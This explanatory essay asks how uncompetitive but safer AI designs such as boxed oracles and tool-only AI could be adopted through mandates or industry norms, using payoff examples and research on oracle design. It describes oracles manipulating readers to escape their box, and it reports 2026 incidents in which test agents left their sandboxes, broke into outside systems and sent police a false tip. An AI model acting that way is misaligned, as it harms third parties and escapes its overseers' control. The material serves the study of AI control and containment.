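# Adopting uncompetitive safe AI designs through regulation or coordination

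## Why a safer design can lose, and three ways to have it adopted

Some proposed designs for artificial intelligence (AI) may be safer than the systems companies sell today, but they are also slower, weaker or more expensive. One is a boxed oracle, which only answers questions and has no other way of affecting the world. Another is tool AI, which produces information or does narrow tasks for a person, who then decides and acts. An agent, by contrast, pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions itself. Some researchers want systems with formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that the system meets a precise specification of what it must and must not do. Others want AI that writes out its reasoning in readable text, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts.

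A company that adopts one of these designs while its rivals do not may lose customers to them, and the safer design may then go unused. Governments have long required costly safety features in cars, aircraft and medicines, and a law or an agreement among companies might do the same for AI. Whether either would work depends a good deal on how much the safer design costs and who is harmed if nobody adopts it.

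### The alignment tax

This cost is usually called the alignment tax. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, a reference entry on an internet forum about AI and reasoning, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned (roughly, that it does what people intend), relative to the cost of an unaligned alternative. Besides spending more money, developers may need more working time or computing power, or the system may perform less well. If the tax is zero, there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system. If aligning a system destroys all of its performance, the only choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. According to the entry, the actual tax probably lies somewhere between these extremes.

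Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Christiano saw two ways to respond. One is to pay the tax, which, according to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, can mean persuading a single developer to pay it or helping a group of developers pay it together. The other is to reduce the tax, either by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tries to reduce it by adding synthetic data to the material a model already learns from. This method needs no new algorithm and appears to reduce general ability only slightly. The paper points out that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple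 to add and does little damage to capability.

Boxed oracles and the other designs above are harder cases, because the restriction that makes them safer also makes them less useful or slower to build. A design is uncompetitive if this disadvantage is so large that a developer adopting it alone would lose to rivals who do not. Someone then has to find a way to compensate for the disadvantage or absorb it.

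Developers have little incentive to adopt a safer but less competitive design voluntarily, because many of the harms from AI fall on third parties. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, for example, the product's price doesn't reflect the harm to the victim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It adds that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first.

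### Expensive to train, or weak once trained

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two ways a design can be uncompetitive. A design is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could build AI this way without losing its whole lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. A system might be cheap to train but useless for most paying work, or it might do everything its rivals can but arrive three years too late.

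Hubinger reviewed eleven proposals and raised serious doubts about whether several could compete. Many of the proposals use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, or transparency tools, which let people inspect a model's inner workings.

| Proposal | What a developer would do | Doubt about training | Doubt about performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | Reward an agent for honesty and cooperation in a simulated world, then inspect it | Complex environments are expensive to run, and learning in them takes a great deal of data | It is hard to build an environment that teaches every task people want done |
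| Debate | Train two copies of a model to argue before a human judge | The need for a human judge limits the amount of training data | |
| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning | Train an agent together with a second model that explains it, and deploy only the second | The developer must train two models, and the second may struggle to predict the first | |
| Imitative amplification with safety checks | Train a model to imitate a person who can consult the model | Progress stalls if models rarely pass the checks | |
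| Microscope AI | Train a model to predict data, then study its insides for knowledge that people can use | | The model takes no actions, so people must do everything |
| STEM AI | Train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics | | Its range of uses may be very limited |
| Narrow reward modeling | Train an agent for one domain from human feedback, and have it halt in unfamiliar conditions | | It yields only fairly narrow systems |

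Whether these doubts hold depends on what the AI is used for. Microscope AI, the proposal nearest to a tool-only design, would not help with small decisions so numerous that hiring people to make them costs too much. But if buyers mainly want a few large decisions made well, as in running a company or directing research, Hubinger thought keeping a person in charge would be fairly cheap. STEM AI might still produce enormous economic gains from medicine or materials.

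The case against boxed oracles is much the same. A person has to read each answer and carry it out, and people are slower and more expensive than software. This argument about labor costs is plausible, but Hubinger took no measurements, and one of the doubts in the table now looks weaker. By 2024 the leading developers had all adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to earn better ratings. That procedure is much simpler than raising cooperative agents in a simulated world, but its spread is still a reason not to treat a 2020 estimate of which designs are competitive as settled.

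Verified systems have more skeptics. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, judges that formal verification is not yet common or practical for the most advanced AI. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) goes further and proves that no general procedure can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems without error, without gaps and in reasonable time. The theorem concerns a verifier that must handle any system, so it does not show how difficult it is to build a system designed from the start to be easy to verify. By contrast, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that advanced AI would itself soon make safety proofs feasible.

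*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) had 53 experts rate 105 areas of AI safety research, including formal verification and provable safety. The experts rated each area's importance (would solving this greatly reduce severe harm?) and tractability (would $10 million over two years bring clear progress?). An area can score well on both and still produce systems that nobody would buy, so the survey doesn't show whether these three designs cost too much. That judgment rests on argument, supported for verification by expert opinion about current practice.

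### Three routes, and an example with two developers

Even if a safer design is as uncompetitive as pessimists expect, three routes could bring it into use. The first is a legal mandate to use the design or to meet a requirement that only some designs can meet.

Developers could also adopt an industry norm, a practice they agree to follow though no law requires it. One anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, suggested that AI developers set up a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, through which they could set minimum standards and police one another.

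The remaining way is for a developer to adopt the safer design alone, which it can do if it is far enough ahead of its nearest rival, in months or in capability, to absorb the disadvantage. Researchers use formal models of AI races to study when this is possible. These models often assume, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does, that spending on safety slows development.

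An invented example shows how the routes differ. Two competing developers can each choose a safe design or the usual one. The safe design costs its adopter an extra $10 million. If only one developer adopts it, that developer also loses $30 million in business to its rival, and the rival gains the same amount. Each adoption reduces the expected harm to society by $60 million, of which $15 million would have fallen on the adopter, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation, and $45 million on other people.

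A developer that adopts the safer design alone pays 10, loses 30 in business and saves 15. That leaves it 25 worse off than if it had done nothing, so neither developer will go first. If both adopt, no business changes hands, and each pays 10 to save 15, a gain of 5. Both would therefore sign an agreement to adopt. But once the rival has adopted, a developer that quietly goes back to the usual design gives up its gain of 5 and takes 30 in business, which makes it 25 better off. The rival has the same incentive, so the agreement will probably collapse unless something enforces it. The penalty for cheating must exceed 25, or 50 if inspectors catch only half of the cheats.

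The picture changes with the cost of the design:

| Cost of the safe design | Result for a developer adopting alone | Result for each if both adopt | Society's net gain per developer if both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −25 | +5 | +50 |
| 25 | −40 | −10 | +35 |
| 70 | −85 | −55 | −10 |

At a cost of 25, both developers are worse off even when both adopt, so they have no reason to agree to adopt. Society would still gain 35 from each adoption. Only a mandate works here out of the three routes, and its penalties must exceed 40, the new gain from cheating. At a cost of 70, the design costs more than the harm it prevents, so a mandate could force developers to adopt it but should not. With these numbers, an enforced norm can work below a cost of 15, a mandate is necessary between 15 and 60, and the design is not worth adopting above 60.

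A lead over competitors helps only when the safer design's cost is low. In the example, the leader would lose less than 30 in business because its customers have nowhere better to go. If the design costs 10, the leader would adopt it alone if doing so lost it less than 5 in business. If the design costs 25, the leader would be 10 worse off even if it lost no business, so it would have to adopt at a loss, on principle.

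Real cases will be messier, partly because the payoffs can change. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the same trap for research standards, which burden a laboratory that adopts them alone, and discusses procurement as a possible way out. If large buyers insist on the standard, the laboratory that adopts it wins business. Liability could also change the payoffs. If courts made each developer pay for all the harm it caused, adopting the design would save a developer 60 instead of 15, and even at a cost of 25 it would come out 5 ahead by adopting alone. That works only if the developer could pay, which is doubtful for a catastrophe.

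A disaster at one company may also hurt the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares the AI industry with nuclear power, where the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged public trust in every operator. It argues that a mandate might therefore raise AI companies' profits as well as public welfare. In the example, suppose that 5 of the 45 in outside harm would fall on the rival. Each developer then gains from a joint agreement at any cost up to 20, instead of 15. But the temptation to cheat is as large as before, because the rival's safe design still protects a developer that cheats.

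A mandate's weak point is that it may not cover every developer. If the law binds one developer but the other works abroad, the bound developer's results are again those in the first column, and some of its customers move to the unsafe design.

### Must safety cost anything?

All of this assumes that the safe design is less competitive, and some researchers think people assume that too readily. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 forum post, argues that alignment can make a system more capable. Its main evidence is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers developed the method partly for safety, and companies with little interest in safety adopted it because customers much prefer the result. The post quotes a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, which found that the training made small models somewhat less capable but improved large ones, with the change at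 roughly 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Buyers also pay for reliability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists worries about reliability and security among the main obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that training AI to obey the law might be an "alignment subsidy". Some restrictions would remove only abilities that no customer needs today, such as planning a billion years ahead. But when an AI plans over months or years, buyers value each extension of how far ahead it can plan.

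Economic theory partly supports the optimists. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a hypothetical company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. Competition generally led those businesses to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit, while the supplier could spend too little because it did not capture the full benefit. Minimum safety rules raised safety investment, though strict ones cut profits. But the analysis leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that more spending on safety never makes the AI less useful, so we can't learn much from it about a design that is uncompetitive because it is less useful.

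Readers of the 2024 post made a related objection. Alignment research may make AI more useful on average while the easiest safe version of a very powerful AI remains harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. Only the second comparison matters to a developer choosing between designs. The evidence from human feedback concerns better behavior in the same kind of system, so it is little help in estimating what a developer would lose by replacing an agent with an oracle. A strict enough safety standard does guarantee some loss of capability. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes a result by Panigrahy and Sharan, who define safety as never making a false claim and show that a safe and trusted system then cannot match people on every task. Few buyers would demand that standard, since people often make false claims themselves.

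Relying on the safety that customers will pay for is also risky. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Improving a system that was too unreliable to sell can move it into this valley. They suggest licensing, so that a regulator could block such a release. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, another forum essay, accepts that safety will become essential to usefulness as AI acts more on its own, but it also doubts that markets will adjust as fast as the technology changes.

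The other reply to the optimists is that even if they are wrong, a design with a positive tax may still be adopted, because governments can require it. Most regulated products would be cheaper, and some would work better, without their safety rules, and governments impose the rules anyway. I would give this reply more weight if the precedents were closer. Most safety rules add a part or a test to a product that people go on using much as before, whereas a law requiring boxed oracles would replace agents with a different product. Renewable energy may be the nearest parallel, since it works on different principles from the old technology and governments promoted it because the old technology harmed the public. But even there, people dispute how much of the progress came from deliberate policy.

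## Boxed oracles

A boxed oracle is an AI that runs on isolated computers and answers questions through a single channel, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They feared that AI could become far more intelligent than people while pursuing faulty goals, and solving that problem in general had proved harder than researchers expected. Restricting what the AI can do looked like a narrower task, but they still found considerable difficulties in controlling an AI that only answers questions.

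Bostrom returned to oracles in *Superintelligence* (2014). He contrasted them with "genies", which carry out a command and wait for the next one, and "sovereigns", which pursue broad goals without waiting for orders. Boxing suits an oracle better than either, because an oracle needs no contact with the world beyond answering questions. He also pointed out that people could get some use out of an oracle they don't trust by asking it questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, factoring a very large number can take years, but anyone with a computer can check the answer instantly by multiplying the factors.

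The weak point of a boxed oracle is its answers, which can still affect the world through the people who read them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the box is otherwise perfectly secure, that at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's release, and that release earns the oracle the highest possible reward. A sufficiently intelligent oracle would then give that answer, whatever the question was. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since a design that is safe in this case should also be safe with a weaker oracle. The paper proposes two designs for this case, the counterfactual oracle and the low-bandwidth oracle.

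### The counterfactual oracle

If a developer always shut the oracle down before anyone read its answer, the oracle would gain nothing by manipulating readers. But it would gain nothing by answering well either. The counterfactual oracle gets around this by earning rewards only for answers that nobody reads:

1. A person asks about something that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
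2. The oracle answers, and chance decides whether people will see the answer.
3. Usually they will. The system first shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then shows people the answer.
4. Occasionally an "erasure" occurs, and nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits three months, compares the answer with the real price and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

In symbols, let F be the true value, o the oracle's answer, and I a marker that equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is I × S(F, o). Here S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose average is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. A common choice is S = −(F − o)². If erasures happen with probability p, the oracle's expected reward is

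−p × [Var(F | erasure) + (E(F | erasure) − o)²]

The oracle can't change the first term, the variance of F, because after an erasure nobody has read anything it wrote. It can only shrink the second term, by setting o equal to E(F | erasure), the expected value of F if the answer stays secret. The oracle gets no extra reward for an answer that would persuade a reader to open the box.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was erased, the company earned a fixed profit. If it was published, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit was 70 percent of the fixed amount plus 60 percent of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. During training, the network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published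 ones, because it was predicting what would happen if nobody saw them. An ordinary oracle, rewarded for being right in public, could have predicted 10.5 for the same company, and publishing that prediction would have raised the profit to 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5).

Whether people want the counterfactual answer depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants predictions that turn out false because people acted on them. That person needs a forecast of what would happen if nobody heard the warning. Such a forecast is less useful to an investor, who trades in a market where other people may have read it too.

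The design also restricts what people can ask. They must specify each question fully in advance, and an automatic system must be able to score the answer. Asking whether a medical treatment works, for example, is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. People must also do without an answer after an erasure. If they asked a second oracle, the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Because the oracle learns only from erasures, at an erasure rate of 1 percent it would learn from one question in a hundred, and three months late in the case of the share price. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning. Its users would never lose an answer, but they would depend more on the accuracy of that imagined world.

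### The low-bandwidth oracle

A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of allowed answers. People choose the list so that no answer on it could lead to the oracle's release, for instance by allowing only messages too short to be dangerous. Suppose the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and people ask which share will perform best over the next week. The oracle names one, people act on the answer, and at the end of the week the system gives the oracle a reward that falls evenly from 1 for the best performer to 0 for the worst. The reward must depend only on that answer. Otherwise the oracle could gain by giving a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together.

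People read every answer here, so predictions can again be self-fulfilling. For example, naming a share may push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, because its answer then determines the result it was asked to predict.

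Other questions are hard to score. If a funder asks an oracle which of several research projects is most likely to succeed and funds only that one, its result can't be compared with anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The method works for many subtle questions, but in this example the funder has to pay for a second project just to grade the oracle's advice.

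### How much fits through the channel

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among 1,024 (2^10) answers carries at most 10 bits. Ordinary office work requires much larger outputs. For example, programmers propose changes to a shared project in batches called pull requests. According to *PR4Code* (2026), 75 percent of pull requests in Java projects and 70 percent in Python projects affected only one or two files, but several modified more than 100 lines.

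A line of text carries about 40 bits if it has 40 characters and each character carries one bit after good compression. Both figures are rough, and the second favors the oracle, since plain text normally takes eight bits per character.

| Software change | Lines | Bits | 10-bit answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line correction | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| Ten-line change | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Large pull request | 100 | 4,000 | 400 |

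To deliver the ten-line change in a single answer, the oracle would have to choose from a list of at least 10^120 possible answers, which nobody could vet. Splitting the change into small answers is not much better. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a developer who trusts messages of up to 5 bits but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. Getting 5 bits from each of two oracles is safe if the developer can verify the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, two halves that are harmless alone may be dangerous in combination. The ten-line change would take 80 such steps, and a programmer usually can't tell whether a small fragment of a change is right before running the whole change.

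Still, the size of an answer is a poor guide to its value. Suppose chemists have listed 1,024 candidate drugs whose quality follows a bell curve. A perfect oracle could identify the best one with a single ten-bit answer, and that drug would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations better than the mean. With 20 bits, enough to choose among about a million candidates, the figure rises only to about 4.9. So the low-bandwidth design rules out most of the writing that people now use AI for, but it could keep much of the value of using AI to make hard choices.

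### Actions, information and time

Many people would remove the limit on answer length and keep the box's other restrictions. The oracle could then write the whole software change, but its owner would still face three disadvantages.

A boxed oracle is less competitive partly because it cannot act. It can suggest a test but not run it, and recommend a supplier but not place the order. This matters most in work made of many small steps that each depend on the result of the previous one, and such work is a large part of the commercial case for agents.

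A boxed oracle also lacks live information, because it has only its training data and whatever people put into the question. It can't look up today's prices or read a fault report a customer sent this morning. People can supply this information, but they have to know in advance what matters. This limit would hurt a security team in the middle of an attack far more than a mathematician, who would lose little.

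Using a boxed oracle also takes human time. Suppose a programmer needs ten minutes to copy the oracle's change into a program, run the tests and report the errors back, and that a typical change takes four rounds. A hundred changes would then take about 67 hours of work that an agent could do by itself. Checking the answers takes more time, but careful companies also check what agents produce, so not all of that time is due to the box. With the low-bandwidth oracle, people do some of the work before they ask the first question. If they vet each of 1,024 possible answers for five minutes, this takes about 85 hours.

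As with microscope AI, these drawbacks hardly matter when the decision is big enough. A company about to spend several years testing a drug can take a few weeks to check first.

### When people follow the advice

A person who decides whether to act on an oracle's answers adds safety only if they can recognize a bad one. People sometimes argue that the person's ability to refuse makes an oracle safe, but if people carry out every answer without understanding it, they and the oracle together amount to a slow agent. Anyone can check the factors of a large number, but probably nobody can judge a ten-year economic plan from a system much more intelligent than its readers, and readers who have watched the last fifty answers succeed may stop trying.

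The two designs from 2017 do not solve this, because they remove only the motive to manipulate people. Suppose a ministry asks a low-bandwidth oracle which of 1,024 pesticides will increase this year's harvest most. The oracle may answer correctly, but the pesticide may poison the groundwater, which the ministry did not ask about. A counterfactual oracle might correctly forecast that a bank will survive with heavy losses if nobody reads the forecast. If depositors then read it and withdraw their money, the bank may fail.

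Bostrom acknowledged in *Superintelligence* that an oracle gives limited protection against foolish use by its operator and could give the operator great power. A perfect box doesn't help with either problem, and it doesn't stop the owner from opening it. Much of the technical work on boxes is about whether an AI could get out, but an owner who could earn more from an agent has a reason to let the AI out.

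The claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. An oracle is safer than an agent with the same abilities when people can check its answers before acting on them and can undo the mistakes they miss.

### Isolation in 2026

The leading developers did not turn their main products into boxed oracles, but they did run some of their tests in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. A model in a sandbox can still run commands and take many steps, so it is a boxed agent rather than an oracle. These tests are still useful evidence about boxing, because an oracle would need the same isolation.

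In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, then searched its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. One happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

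The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately connected models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute enabled internet access by default in its hacking tests at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, so we can't infer from this figure how often a model on sale would do the same.

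In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic made isolation the default for hacking tests: no internet access, no outside connection except to the model itself, and a configuration check before every evaluation. It also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to the same practices.

The second step came on October 9, when Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, some of them on US government websites. Europa Press's *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that in one case Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and quotes Anthropic as calling the impact of these behaviors minimal. Anthropic nevertheless cut off internet access for all its internal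 evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring stop such behavior.

This broad suspension is temporary and applies to tests. The August practices exempt customers who use models with the normal safeguards, so Anthropic's paying users kept a product with internet access. Anthropic accepts that some evaluations may need the internet, and its staff must postpone those or build an imitation of the web while the suspension lasts.

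Isolation can also make a test worse if the task depends on the missing connection. Anthropic has found that models given impossible tasks often look for unwanted ways to complete them, and it tells testers to confirm that every task is solvable. An agent that needs the internet but doesn't have it has been given an impossible task. An oracle should have less trouble, as long as it is allowed to answer "I don't know".

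### A rule for risky tests, or a few valuable questions

A law that required every AI to be boxed would impose all of these burdens on every user. A mandate limited to risky tests would be much less burdensome. Customers don't need the output of hacking tests, so a developer that isolates its tests mainly loses time and loses little business to rivals that don't. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models while it worked out the new practices, and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

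Most of the benefit goes to the outsiders whose systems stay intact. In the example of the two developers, this would be a safe design with a small disadvantage and a small gain from cheating, so even an industry norm might hold. Anthropic's practices could become such a norm, although so far it has asked its own testing partners to follow them and has not agreed on them with its rivals. In August it also called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace, which would spread the burden of such pauses.

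The four set-up mistakes are the best argument for legally requiring isolation. Anthropic believed those tests were isolated, so a promise to isolate them would have changed nothing. A useful rule would require evidence of isolation before each run, perhaps from an inspector outside the testing team, and would let a regulator approve exceptions for tests that need the internet. Proofs about the sandbox software might one day be part of that evidence. A voluntary norm could have the same terms, but it would not bind a developer that refused to join.

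For useful work outside testing, a boxed oracle best suits a developer with a lead and a short list of valuable questions. If checking one answer takes 1,000 hours at $200 an hour, it costs $200,000, which is worth paying to identify a drug worth $500 million but not to fix ten lines of code. The developer could keep its current business by boxing only its strongest unreleased model and selling older ones as agents. It would give up what the new model could have earned as an agent, and the arrangement would last only while rivals had no equally good model to sell. If the boxed model kept giving excellent answers, the developer would find it harder to keep it boxed, because it would see how much the model might earn outside the box.

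## Tool-only AI and the advantage of agents

Tool AI is less restricted than a boxed oracle because it can use live information and needs no isolated computer, but a person still has to act on its output. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a nonprofit that hoped to give a future superhuman AI a safe goal. Karnofsky thought that switching on such an AI would have a more than 90% chance of ending badly, even if a hundred experts had checked the design. He preferred AI with no goal of its own.

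Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another. As Karnofsky described them, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given their data. An agent then executes that action, whereas a tool shows the user the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. He argued that programmers can separate these steps in nearly all software, so they could leave out the execution and still have an extraordinarily useful program.

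Critics objected that a tool needs data and that collecting data is an action. Karnofsky answered that the tool could work with the data it had and explain what else it would collect and why. Once some kinds of collection had proved safe, people could let it do them without approval. Other critics expected that teams racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that such teams would ignore any safety method that slowed them down, so the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He thereby more or less conceded that tool AI would not outcompete agents on its own.

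*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, raises a different problem. When someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, because the AI may be the most capable resource that person owns. One reader replied that a driver who asks the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get directions to Timbuktu. Both points seem right, since a question about a route leaves little room for a plan that turns the AI into an agent, while a request to maximize a company's profit over ten years leaves plenty.

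### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler offered a way to keep requests narrow. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task and then stopping. Translation is his main example. A translator benefits from deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but if its developers train it for quality and efficiency, it will spend its computation only on translating.

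Broad projects would combine many services. In medical research, separate systems could model cells, run experiments and compare proposals, while people decided which projects to fund and which treatments to try on patients. Law and ethics already require human oversight of much of this work, so Drexler counted that oversight as part of the job rather than a delay.

Drexler's collection of AI services includes stable agents built for particular tasks, and he warned that the collection would make dangerous general agents easier to build. His claim is weaker than Karnofsky's because he argued only that people would gain little by handing everything to one general agent.

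Drexler also asked where competition would force people to give up control. He thought that in missile guidance or financial trading, the side that waits for a human decision may lose. Strategy is different because people usually have time to think, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A government can even approve in advance a plan that includes very fast responses, as the United States has long done with nuclear strategy.

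### Why agents might win anyway

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete tool AIs because people are slow and because acting makes an AI more capable.

The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes a fraction h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole job at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a human overseer causes half of the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed. As the software improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining time, and the gain from removing that person grows.

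Human input may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where each player consults a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. The case for removing the person is unusually strong in chess, because a game has a definite winner. A person supervising an agent with access to a bank account also watches for harms that nobody thought to include in its instructions.

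Customers mostly want results rather than advice. A traveler, for example, would rather be at the destination than have good directions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, points out that companies were deliberately building agents by 2025 because users wanted them and investors were excited about them.

### Learning by acting

Branwen's less obvious argument is that agents will be more capable, because an AI that can choose what to look at, how long to compute and which data to collect will learn more from the same effort. Suppose a chemist wants to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing doses at random takes about 1,000 tests. Ten tests are enough if each one halves the remaining range, because 2^10 is 1,024.

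The Go program AlphaGo illustrates the same advantage. It first reached professional level by learning to predict human players' moves. It became superhuman only by playing against itself, because it then met positions that no human game contained. Similarly, a large collection of random robot arm movements may not include a single successful grip, so the system must try a movement, see what happens and try a better one.

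Branwen adds a simple proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only answer and perform like a tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it should not act. It also compares only performance, so it leaves out what happens when an action goes wrong.

But most of these actions take place before anyone uses the finished product. A developer can let a program choose its own training examples, or play Go against itself in a simulation, and then sell a system that only gives advice. Drexler also distinguished developing a service from providing it. Even the drug tests don't strictly require an agent. A tool could propose each of the ten doses, and if a test takes a day, waiting a minute for human approval adds almost no delay. Tools are at a significant disadvantage in learning only when the AI must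 take many quick actions in the real world.

In another reply, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted that agents are useful and that companies will build them, but he thought most of their intelligence came from first training a language model to predict text from a fixed collection. He estimated that this stage used 99.9 percent of the computation for the chatbots of that time. A small amount of further training then made the model into a useful assistant. Prediction scales well because training can make trillions of small corrections to the model without waiting for it to act and receive a reward.

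Developers have since spent much more on reinforcement learning, so Barak's figure is probably too high for current models. If he is still broadly right, a tool need not be much less intelligent than an agent. But a tool would also be easy to convert into an agent, because someone with a powerful predictor has already paid nearly all the cost of an agent, and the conversion costs little compared with what the agent may earn.

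### Where a tool stops being a tool

Turning a tool AI into an agent can take such a small change that it is hard to say when it happened. A language model that suggests computer commands is a tool if a person reads each one and types it in. If a few lines of ordinary code send the suggestions straight to the computer instead, the same model becomes the core of an agent.

Even Google Maps is a doubtful example of a tool-only AI. Branwen points out that Google earns advertising revenue from it, probably runs constant experiments on its users and collects data on where they drive. When thousands of drivers follow the same directions, they change the traffic, sometimes for the worse, and the results feed back into the system. Google Maps therefore steers a city's traffic to some extent, although nobody designed it to.

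Coding products show the same difficulty. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts them into three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types. Supervised agents edit files and run tests while the programmer watches and approves. Autonomous agents take an assignment, work alone and return a finished pull request. But products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work as supervised or autonomous agents, depending on the task and on how closely the user watches. Even an autonomous agent is a tool with respect to the final decision, because a person can still refuse to merge its pull request.

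Asking which actions an AI can take without a person's approval is therefore more useful than asking whether it is a tool or an agent. Any law meant to keep AI a tool would have to specify those actions.

### What approval costs

In a hypothetical task, an AI has to take 200 actions of 10 seconds each, and a person needs one minute to approve each action. Working alone, the AI finishes in about 33 minutes. The table also includes times for a better AI that needs only one second per action.

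| Actions a person approves | Total time at 10 seconds per action | Total time at 1 second per action | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 min | 3 min | 0 |
| Every twentieth | 43 min | 13 min | 10 min |
| All 200 | 3 h 53 min | 3 h 23 min | 3 h 20 min |

Full approval makes the task take seven times as long with the slower AI and 61 times as long with the faster one, because only the AI's part of the work has shrunk. So the alignment tax on a pure tool rises as AI gets faster, even if approving an action takes no longer than before. A buyer who insists on full approval gains little from the better AI, since a tenfold increase in its speed shortens the job by only 13 percent.

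The times are also correct only if someone is always waiting to approve the next action. If the approver is in a meeting, the AI stops until the meeting ends.

Approving every twentieth action takes much less time than approving all 200, but it adds little safety. If one action is harmful and could be any of the 200, the person has a 1 in 20 chance of seeing it before it takes effect. The same ten minutes could add much more safety if the person reviewed the actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a payment or deleting a customer's records. If there are only ten of these, the person can approve every one and the task still takes 43 minutes. Someone must first identify them correctly, though, which can be difficult because a harmless-looking command can delete a database.

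### People bought agents

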